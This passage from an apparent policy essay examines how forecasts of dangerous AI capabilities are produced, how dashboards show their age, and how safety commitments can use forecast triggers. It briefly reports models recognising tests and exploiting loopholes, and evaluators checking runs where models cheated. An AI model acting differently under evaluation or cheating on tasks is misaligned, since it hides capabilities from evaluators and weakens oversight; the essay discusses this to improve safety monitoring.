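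Some of the bots may also be copying existing forecasts. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the market price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Copying is a serious problem for a warning system because it can make an outdated aggregate look current without updating it. The operator should hide the current aggregate from the bot, as Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts.

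Forecasting bots may help least with predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one in November. A single surprise like this is weak evidence of bias, but he describes such underestimates as a yearly pattern. Refreshing a biased forecast every day keeps it current but doesn't remove the bias.

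### Shared errors and outdated knowledge

Averaging forecasts from many bots helps much less than averaging forecasts from many people if the bots make the same mistakes. If forecasts have independent errors of 18 points, as in the earlier example, the average of ten has an error of about 6 points. If the errors of every pair of bots have a correlation of 0.6, the error is 14.4 points for the average of ten and 14 for the average of 100, so agreement among 100 such bots is hardly more reassuring than agreement among ten.

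Forecasting bots are prone to making the same errors because they tend to use the same few models and news services, and some share instructions. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same prompt, which included the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Metaculus used a single prompt to compare the underlying models fairly, and the advice is sensible for most political questions. On questions about AI capabilities, however, it could make all 65 bots predict too little change.

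In the summer tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, a far worse result than the ten best bots had. Weak bots explain at least part of the difference. Jenkins and Cardei found that differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variation in models' final Brier scores, and differences between models for 0.5%. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so would questions that are hard for everyone. An operator who uses several bots should choose ones whose past errors differ, and count their agreement as roughly one opinion until she has evidence that it deserves more weight.

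Outdated training knowledge is a shared error that matters especially for AI questions. A model has little information about events after its training data end, including the release of the newest AI models. When asked about a record score, it may compare it with a year-old record and treat ordinary progress as a leap, or it may discount the report because the new model's name isn't in its training data. Metaculus cites the Daily Oracle benchmark, on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Access to current news reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

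Bot makers also told Metaculus that their bots sometimes treated open questions as resolved and entered near-certain forecasts. On a warning dashboard, one such mistake could set off a false alarm. The operator can limit how extreme a bot's forecasts are, as many successful bot makers do. The operator can also start each run with today's date, the question's status and a dated list of the current records.

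A promising option is to use the bot as an alarm. It makes a new forecast each day, and a person reviews the question if that forecast differs by more than 15 points from the bot's forecast at the last human review. This comes close to the engineers' threshold rule, because the bot can estimate, imperfectly but with little effort, how far the informed forecast has moved. If the bot's forecasts vary randomly by 5 points from run to run, that variation alone would set off the alarm about once a month on each question. Running the bot again before alerting anyone would remove most of these false alarms.

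The operator will also have to replace the underlying model from time to time to keep its knowledge current. The new model may give 45% where the old one gave 30% on the same evidence. She should run both on the same day and log the difference, or the chart will show a 15-point jump that looks like a response to new evidence.

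## Showing how old the information on a dashboard is

The date at the top of a dashboard is a poor guide to the age of its contents. A page updated this morning may show last month's test of a model that its developer finished last winter, next to even older forecasts. Readers can allow for these delays only if the dashboard shows them.

### How quickly trackers add new models

METR's time-horizon page has a dated log, so its delays are easy to measure. From March 2025 to May 2026, METR added models on 15 dates, about once a month on average, but the gaps ranged from one day to ten weeks. In mid-August 2026, the latest addition was from 8 May, and METR named three recent models that had no time-horizon estimate: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

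The delays for individual models vary just as much. The release dates below come from Epoch AI, except Claude Opus 4.5's, which comes from *The Autonomous Frontier*.

| Model | Released | Added by METR | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |

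Google released Gemini 3 Pro six days before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, but Gemini 3 Pro reached METR's page 46 days after Opus 4.5 did. A same-day result like the one for o3 is possible only if the evaluator has access before the release.

Checking takes up most of the time METR needs to evaluate a model. METR runs each model six times on every task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but the software breaks and some tasks need fixing. Staff then look for runs in which the model cheated, and several people review the suspicious ones.

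Trackers that use shorter tests can publish results much sooner. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. On 17 November, within days of GPT-6.2 Astra's release, the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked the model second to Claude Fable 5.2 and five points above GPT-6 Astra.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Models score higher for doing well on harder tests, so the index can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI updates the data "periodically", without a stated schedule. An old copy of the index soon has the wrong model at the top. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, but no other model had led for much more than three months.

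Some trackers copy their numbers from others. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* and a chart by the writer Dror Poleg both take their figures directly from METR. The same figure on all three sites is therefore a single measurement, and METR's delay carries over to the two copies.

In September 2026, Poleg's *The Task Horizon* listed its chart's latest observation as April 2026 and the expected cadence as monthly, so anyone could see that new data were overdue. But the chart plots models by release date, so April is probably when the newest model came out, not when METR measured it. The line also shows the highest horizon so far, so it looks equally flat whether AI has stopped improving or nobody has measured a new model.

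### A yearly report that needed updates

The *International AI Safety Report* first appeared in January 2025. It added two short updates that autumn, after concluding that a yearly report couldn't keep up with the field. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

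Short updates are a sensible compromise because they let a team revise the chapters that have changed without repeating the whole review, but the full edition still goes out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months later, METR put the longest 80% time horizon at just over three hours. The two figures are only loosely comparable, but the February one was outdated by May. A dashboard that uses such a report should therefore show the date of the measurement behind each claim as well as the date of the edition.

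### Delays that a publication date hides

Companies often have stronger models than the ones that public trackers measure. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models, but METR had already tested a stronger one privately. On 9 November, METR (2026) published its observations of that model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The observations dated from 23 September, 47 days earlier.

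Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to publish what it learns. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A dashboard can show such a conclusion and its date, but forecasters can't check the reasoning or judge how quickly the conclusion will go out of date.

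The operator can at least state how large the hidden gap might be. If companies are three months ahead of their public models, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the longest horizon inside a company is about 1.8 times the longest public one. The entry should say that three months is an assumption. Once published, dates like METR's 23 September give a minimum gap for particular models, and the operator can collect them to improve the estimate.

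The other hidden delay comes from tests that models have nearly maxed out. Suppose a test's hardest part is ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. With the curve from the first section, the expected number of tasks solved rises like this:

| Model's true 50% horizon | Tasks solved out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 5.0 |
| 32 hours | 6.5 |
| 64 hours | 7.7 |
| 128 hours | 8.6 |
| 256 hours | 9.2 |

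The first doubling adds about one and a half tasks to the score, and the last adds about half a task. Luck alone typically moves a score in this range by one task or more, so an evaluator could easily miss the later doublings. A forecaster who sees almost the same score and confirms her old forecast has done a review but learned very little from it.

METR's original tasks had reached this stage by early 2026. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. On 8 May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks it added in November will also become too easy for new models. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and they recommend tests that get new questions every month.

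A test that is too hard has the same fault. A tracker that counted only the AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff found useful would have stayed at zero. But on METR's graded scale, Newsroom America reports, newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. A display that records only pass or fail would give no warning as models approached that standard.

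A score can also be too low because the model behaved differently under test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability before release. Showing the date of a score won't reveal this problem, however recent the date is.

### What each entry should show

A reader needs five things next to a forecast: the date of the newest evidence, the date of the last review, the median age of the forecasts, the share of forecasters who have revised since the last major release, and a visible mark when the entry has passed a limit. The operator should set this limit in advance. The limit used here requires half the forecasters to review their forecasts within 14 days of a major release.

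The entry below is for the hacking-test example on 24 May, when eight of the 20 forecasters had moved from 30% to 80%.

| Item | Shown on 24 May |
|---|---|
| Question | Will any public model pass the hacking test by 31 December? |
| Forecast, all 20 forecasters | 50% |
| Forecast, the 8 who have reviewed since the release | 80% |
| Newest evidence | Outside test finished 3 May, published 10 May |
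| Last review of the entry by the operator | 11 May |
| Median age of the forecasts | 68 days |
| Reviewed since the last major release (12 April) | 8 of 20, all of whom changed their forecast |
| Not covered | Unreleased models, assumed to be three months ahead |
| Status | **Overdue since 26 April** |

An official who saw only the 50% average would wait another three weeks for it to reach the government's 60% trigger. The full entry shows her that all eight forecasters who have reviewed their forecasts since the release are well above 60%, so she can ask the other 12 to review theirs now. The 80% shouldn't automatically replace the main forecast, because the eight may have misread the test in the same way. The overdue mark would have appeared on 26 April, a week before the evaluator finished testing and seven weeks before the average reached 60%.

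The median age is easy to misread because it can fall sharply while many forecasts remain unreviewed. With 20 forecasts, it is the midpoint between the ages of the tenth and eleventh newest. If three more people reviewed their forecasts on 24 May and moved to 80%, the median age would drop from 68 days to 14 or less. Nine people would still not have reviewed theirs, and the average forecast would be 57.5%, just below the trigger. The share reviewed is therefore the better guide after a release, while the median age is more useful in quiet months. Both should be calculated from the date each forecast was last reviewed, even if the review didn't change it.

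The dashboard should date the operator's review separately. If an entry showed only the date of the most recent activity, one forecaster's click would make the whole entry look new. The review should check whether the question still makes sense, whether the evidence list is complete and whether the test can still register progress. If the test can't, the entry should give the result as a range, such as "above 16 hours", instead of an exact number.

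Entries should also name the version of the test, because a result can change when the model hasn't. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. If time horizons double every four months, that equals about two and a half months of progress. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). In mid-August, the questions and answers on METR's page still gave GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, the estimate from before both changes. Together, the two changes should have raised it to at least 2 hours 50 minutes. The old figure does little harm in an explanatory note, but a forecaster who used it as a starting point would begin too low.

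### Too many warnings and too many decimals

People stop reading warnings that are always on. The US government learned this from the five-level, colour-coded terrorism scale it introduced in March 2002. In nine years, the national level never fell below the middle one. The level for air travel stayed at orange, the second-highest, from August 2006 until the scale was dropped. Officials had no deadline for lowering a warning or justifying keeping it, and travellers who saw "orange" for a fourth year learned nothing about what to do.

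The Department of Homeland Security replaced the scale in April 2011. Under the new system, an alert describes a particular threat and lapses on a set date unless the department extends it. This fixed the scale's worst fault, because someone now has to decide to keep a warning in force. But the department can still renew warnings indefinitely. In 2015 it added bulletins about general threats, which also expire, and from January 2021 to November 2023 it issued eight of them with hardly a break. There is also no controlled comparison showing that the public pays more attention to the new alerts.

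The number of forecasts that a dashboard marks as old depends mostly on the limit the operator sets. Suppose there are 100 quiet questions, each due for review every three months. If the operator marks every forecast older than 30 days, each question will be marked for two months out of three, and about 67 marks will be showing at any time. Readers will soon ignore them. If she instead marks only questions that a major release affects and that forecasters haven't reviewed in time, a release relevant to ten questions will add at most ten marks. Quiet questions need a mark only when they miss their scheduled review.

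An overdue mark should have its own deadline, perhaps another 14 days. By then the operator must either get the reviews or replace the number with "no current forecast", keeping the old number and its date underneath. If a forecast of a dangerous capability just disappeared, readers might think the danger had passed when the forecasters had only stopped looking. Terrorism alerts are different, because when one disappears, people can reasonably assume that the government no longer sees that threat.

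The objection about false precision is also partly right. METR gave the 80% horizon of the Mythos preview as 3 hours 6 minutes, but the estimate is not precise enough for the six minutes to be meaningful. ErnestScribbler found that just allowing for people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise METR's horizons by 28 to 47%. Scores on Epoch AI's index are also imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that interval covers roughly six months of progress.

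Small leads on such an index may therefore mean little, and they can hide more important differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. The software score is probably more relevant to a threshold about hacking, although neither score measures hacking directly.

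The operator can still update just as often and record every change in a log, which is needed to test for slow updating. Readers can be shown a rounded number and notified only when a forecast crosses a trigger or an entry becomes overdue. With random errors of 18 points per person, the average of 20 forecasts is uncertain by about 4 points, so rounding to the nearest 5 loses little. However, the trigger has to use the unrounded average. If the trigger is 60%, an average of 58% would otherwise round up to it, and officials would reasonably ask whether they were supposed to act.

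## Writing safety commitments that depend on forecasts

A forecast that crosses a trigger protects people only if someone has committed to act on it. AI companies have published many such commitments, but nearly all depend on tests of existing models rather than forecasts. The laws that cover the largest companies mostly require them to publish and review their commitments.

### What the current texts require

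Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose present version took effect on 8 July, contains the clearest example of a forecast as a trigger. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automating AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. The company need only "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can meet the threshold on a forecast alone.

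OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) rely mainly on measurements. OpenAI assesses whether a model has reached High or Critical capability, and Google DeepMind whether it has reached a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without further safeguards.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code, requires companies that sign it to define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A template framework from METR (2025), based mostly on the code, has a section for these estimates. The estimates themselves don't trigger any safeguards. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company has to act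 if it judges a model's risk unacceptable, using tiers with a safety margin.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 lets each company set its own capability thresholds but requires it to review its framework at least once a year.

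| Text | What sets off action | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Its models could replace all its researchers | Measurement |
| Anthropic's policy | AI doubles the pace of progress, or Anthropic expects it to | Measurement or forecast |
| Anthropic's policy | A new risk report falls due every three to six months | Review date |
| OpenAI's framework | A model reaches the High or Critical level | Measurement |
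| Google DeepMind's framework | A model reaches a critical capability level | Measurement |
| EU code | A model's risk is unacceptable under the company's own tiers | Measurement |
| EU code | None (the company estimates when it will reach a higher tier) | Forecast without an action |
| SB 53 | The framework is a year old | Review date |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A serious incident has happened | Event |

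Anthropic's strongest promise is to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise depends on two forecasts. It applies if Anthropic has developed, or "will imminently develop", a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Clear evidence for the second forecast will be rare because it is about rivals' unpublished work, and with several companies only months apart, the promise may never apply.

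### How the promises have changed

OpenAI (2023) described its first framework as a way to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect" against catastrophic risks. It promised tighter security if a model reached high risk or if the company forecast that one would. In the 2025 version, the main safeguards depend on the level a model has already reached.

Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal view from inside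 the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although many people had thought of it as binding.

The early policy also contained a rough forecast. It required Anthropic to test its models every three months, with a margin wide enough to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) short of the threshold. A year later, Anthropic reported that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, and that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced the margin with informal estimates and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Each change is defensible, but together they lengthened the time between tests and weakened the allowance for progress during that time. Anthropic noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

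The research threshold has changed twice since February. In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold means a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which takes more than doubling researchers' productivity. If normal progress multiplies effective compute by nine in a year, doubled progress multiplies it by 81. In July, the company added that the threshold isn't met if AI speeds up research but other factors hold the overall pace steady. A June forecast of when Anthropic would cross the threshold was therefore due for review in July, even if there had been no news about AI.

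### A threshold met on expectation

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the new model's effect on the pace of the company's research was "in line with current trends". Ten weeks later, the company announced that it had met the threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the change through three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models.

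The measurements were ambiguous at the time. Anthropic did not think that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, and METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. The threshold of 2 was well inside METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted the same METR report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

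The announcement may have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, 118 days before the announcement. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but according to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations, however, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

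Allowing a forecast to count was useful here because Anthropic could act without first settling whether the true figure was 1.8 or 2.2. The actions it plans at this threshold are fairly modest: ambitious security research, complete logs of its important development work and outside review of its risk reports. On 30 November it also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy requires delays only in two situations that depend on competitors, so readers could not have predicted the pause from the threshold alone.

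### When a measurement comes too late

Safeguards take time to build. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set on 19 February 2026 to become at least as good at finding ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. The company gave itself a little over ten months and met the goal in seven and a half.

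Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, and evaluators raise the alarm when a model reaches 40 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models will reach the dangerous level 7.2 months later. If testing and publication take one month and the decision takes another, 5.2 months remain to build safeguards. A safeguard that takes nine months to build will be almost four months late.

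The safeguard will be ready in time only if the alarm comes 11 months before models reach the dangerous level. At the current pace, that means raising the alarm at about 19 hours, an eighth of the dangerous level. At the old doubling time of seven months, 54 hours would have been early enough, so a margin that was adequate then is much too small now. Setting such a margin requires a forecast of the growth rate, and that forecast can become outdated. Google DeepMind recognised this in its February 2025 framework, which planned an "alert threshold" for cases where a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

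A developer that can hold a model back until the safeguards are ready has less need of a forecast (see the first section), but some dangers begin before release. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It reported this quickly, having reached the conclusion the night before it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but the model already existed. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and a test of a finished model comes too late to show that those safeguards are needed.

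### Building a trigger step by step

Suppose a government wants every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders before AI can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The screening system takes nine months to build. Because of the review interval, forecasts may be up to three months old when officials read them. Officials then need one month to decide. The forecast must therefore extend 3 + 1 + 9 = 13 months ahead.

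The age of a forecast affects how far ahead it needs to look. A forecast entered on 1 January may still be the current one on 1 April. If officials read it then and decide by 1 May, the system will be ready on 1 February of the next year, 13 months after the forecast. A forecast that looked only nine months ahead would end on 1 October and miss the last four months before the system was ready.

The forecast window has to move forward over time to stay the same length. A question about whether something will happen "by 31 December" covers the next 12 months when asked at the start of January, but only the next three when asked at the start of October. The operator can ask a new question at each review, or ask for probabilities by several dates and interpolate. If a forecaster gives 2% by the end of June and 8% by the end of December, linear interpolation gives about 5% by the end of September.

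Other delays lengthen the window. If the question counts only public models but the danger starts inside a company, the three-month gap assumed earlier extends it from 13 months to 16. The nine months should be a cautious estimate, because a median estimate would make the system late half the time. If forecasters review the question every month, the window shrinks from 13 months to 11, which they can probably forecast more accurately.

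#### Choosing the probability

The next step is to decide how likely the capability must be before the government acts. Meteorologists have long used a simple rule for such choices, known as the cost-loss rule. Acting costs C whether or not the event happens. If the event happens and nobody has acted, the loss is L. Acting is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If the screening system costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units, the trigger is a probability of 1/20, or 5%. The full commitment might read: "If a current forecast gives at least a 5% chance that a model will reach this capability within 13 months, we will start building the screening system within one month and finish it within ten."

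By the same rule, the government's 60% trigger in the hacking-test example is sensible only if an attack would cost about 1.7 times as much as the defences. If an attack would cost 20 times as much, the trigger should be 5%, and the forecasters' 30% in January was already six times that.

The 5% depends on several assumptions, and the text of a commitment should state them so that others can revise the figure.

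| Change to the assumptions | Trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Screening prevents only half of the loss | 10% |
| If the capability doesn't arrive in time, the system keeps 40% of its value for later | 3% |
| Forecasters give events like this half the probability they deserve | 2.5% |

The last row matters for AI because AI forecasts have a record of being too low. Superforecasters gave a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad a 2.3% chance, which would not have set off a 5% trigger, though the experts' 8.6% would have.

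The rule also compares acting now with never acting, but the alternative is often to wait for the next review. Suppose the forecast is 5% and the risk is spread evenly over the 13 months. Waiting three months leaves people unprotected while the capability has about a 1.15% chance of arriving. Multiplied by the harm of 20 units, that is an expected loss of about 0.23 units. Waiting saves the full unit if the next review shows that the system isn't needed, so waiting is better only if there is more than a 23% chance that the next review will cancel the project. Near the trigger, the choice between acting and waiting makes little difference on average. At a forecast of 15%, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 0.7 units, and waiting is hard to justify.

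In these figures, the loss is an amount of money that the government could bear. Most people would want to act at a lower probability than C/L if the country couldn't recover from the loss.

### When a forecast expires

Sooner or later, a forecast will pass its three-month limit without a review. The commitment should state what happens then, because any default gives somebody a reason to delay the review.

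| Default | Main cost | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last number | Action starts too late, or continues without need | Whoever prefers the old number |
| Require a new forecast by a deadline | Forecasters' time and a longer window | Whoever can use up the extra time |
| Fall back on a measured trigger | The warning time that the forecast provided | A developer whose models still score below the threshold |
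| Act as if the threshold were met | A safeguard that may not be needed | Whoever wants the safeguard and can hold up the forecast |

Suppose forecasters gave 3% in January, and would raise that to 10% after a model released in March. If the default is to keep the last forecast, a company that would have to pay for the safeguard gains by not organising the April review. If the old forecast was above the 5% threshold, supporters of the safeguard gain by leaving it alone. Keeping the last forecast is the worst of the four defaults, and a commitment that doesn't mention expiry has probably adopted it by accident.

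A deadline for a new forecast is better, but people will tend to use all the time it allows. With a 30-day extension, the forecast can be four months old, so the question has to cover the next 14 months. There also needs to be a consequence for missing the deadline. Anthropic's policy has a process for reporting noncompliance, but a late risk report doesn't automatically trigger any safeguard. When Anthropic missed its testing deadline by three days, it responded by extending the testing interval. The delay did no harm, but outsiders can't rely on a deadline if the company can extend it after missing it.

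Falling back on a measured trigger has no downside until a model passes the test. The safeguard then takes nine months to build, so this default suits a developer that can hold the model back for that long. It is a poor choice for DNA screening, because the government has no control over the model's release.

Acting as if the threshold were met gives the company that will pay for the safeguard a strong reason to keep forecasts current. With the costs above, this default wastes 0.6 units on average if the true probability is 2%, and saves 1 unit if it is 10%. Anthropic has used something like it. By February 2026, the company was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier research threshold. It had therefore promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A report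 costs much less than a safeguard, so the promise was much easier to keep.

For DNA screening, a reasonable clause would combine these defaults. When a forecast expires, an outside organisation has 30 days to supply a new one. If it doesn't, the government starts the cheap parts of the work, such as design and contracts, as if the forecast had crossed 5%. If another 30 days pass without a forecast, it starts the expensive parts. A measured trigger stays in force throughout. The organisation that supplies the forecast shouldn't gain from the project, or it would have a reason to miss both deadlines.

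### Companies that forecast their own obligations

A company that forecasts its own progress knows more than anyone outside, but it also pays for the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit and an accident would cost 20, of which the company would bear 5 and the public 15. Under the cost-loss rule, the company's own interest is to act only when the probability reaches 1/5, or 20%. When the public's losses are included, the right trigger is 1/20, or 5%.

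Scoring the company's forecasts for accuracy would do little to stop it from shading them. If it believes the probability is 6% but enters 4.9% to stay below the threshold that triggers a safeguard, its expected Brier score gets worse by (0.06 − 0.049)², or about 0.0001. No plausible reward for accuracy would make that difference outweigh the cost of the safeguard. An auditor would also need thousands of resolved questions to notice a bias that small.

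Outsiders often can't check the forecasts either. According to Zinner, METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish because of Anthropic's redactions. In the prospectus, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it means, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that framework more broadly for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

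Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold when it could have stayed silent, which is some evidence of good faith, but the circumstances were unusual. A company selling shares can be sued for leaving out a known risk, and some investors may welcome the news that AI is speeding up its research. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that pressure for profits after the sale will test the company's commitments.

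A better arrangement is to let people who don't pay for the safeguard make the forecast, with access to the company's evidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could submit a probability without publishing the evidence behind it. Another option is to aggregate forecasts across the industry, which the European Commission is considering, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. An industry average makes it harder for one company to skew the forecast, but all the companies share an interest in a low number, so it doesn't replace outside forecasters.

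### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a government will make companies pause development if the forecast chance of a dangerous capability reaches 5%, and the actual chance is 10% without a pause and 2% with one. Under this rule no forecast can be correct, because any forecast of 5% or more triggers a pause that lowers the chance to 2%, and any forecast below 5% leaves the chance at 10%.

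The solution is to ask how likely the capability is within 13 months if nobody pauses. The answer is 10% whatever the government does afterwards. But if the government does pause, the condition fails and nobody can score the forecast. Over time, the operator could score only the forecasts below the trigger, which are less important. She would have to judge the others indirectly, for example by scoring the same forecasters on related questions that a pause doesn't affect.

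The problem is smaller for safeguards that don't slow AI down. Screening DNA orders affects whether a novice can do harm, but not whether a model can guide the novice through a laboratory procedure. The trigger question should therefore be about the capability rather than the number of deaths, because a successful safeguard would prevent deaths and make a forecast of them look mistaken.

### Flickering and false alarms

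A forecast near the trigger will cross it repeatedly because of random error. Suppose the trigger and the right probability are both 5%, and each quarterly forecast has a random error of 1 point. About half the forecasts will be above the trigger, so there is a 94% chance that at least one of the four in a year will be. If the government started and stopped a nine-month project with each crossing, it would pay most of the cost and might never finish.

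The usual remedy is to use separate levels for starting and stopping. The government could start at 5% and stop only if the forecast is below 3% at two reviews in a row. If the right number stays at 5%, the forecast will fall below 3% by error about 2% of the time, and almost never twice in a row. The lower level doesn't prevent false starts, however. If the right number is 4%, each review has a 16% chance of reaching 5% by luck, so the chance of this happening at least once in four reviews is about 50%. The average loss from a false start at 4% is only 0.2 units, which is too small to justify a long confirmation period.

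The government should also expect most of its actions to look unnecessary. If it acts at exactly 5% and the forecasts are sound, the capability will not arrive within the window 19 times out of 20. Twenty screening systems would cost 20 units and avoid one loss of 20, which is the balance the rule is meant to strike. Officials who haven't explained this in advance will struggle to defend the third or fourth project. The government could publish the expected share of false alarms with the commitment, and choose safeguards that are useful even if the capability doesn't arrive, such as DNA screening, which also catches people who want to make a virus without AI.

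When a safeguard has no other use, cheap first steps are more valuable. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding requirements. Similarly, a government could order a safeguard's design when the forecast probability reaches 2% and its construction at 5%, so that a false alarm at the lower level wastes little money.

### The case for measured triggers alone

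A test result is easier to verify than a forecast, and AI forecasts have a mixed record. Critics of using forecasts to trigger safety commitments can point to SecureBio's virology test, where a commitment based on the median forecast would have taken effect years too late.

But the important measurements also involve judgement. OpenAI based its August decision partly on expert assessments, and concluded only that it could not rule the capability out. Even with deep access to Anthropic, METR could only narrow the pace of progress to between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace. Amodei proposes laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help. If the limit had been twice the old pace, a regulator with METR's evidence could not have told whether Anthropic was breaking it.

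A measured trigger is better than a forecast for a safeguard that takes only a few weeks to build, even if the developer can't hold the model back, because a forecast would add work and false alarms without gaining much time. DNA screening takes too long to build for a measured trigger to be the better choice.

Even there, the commitment should also include a trigger based on measured results, and the government should act on whichever trigger is met first. In the hacking-test example, if the government had also promised to act on the published test result, it could have started 35 days earlier.
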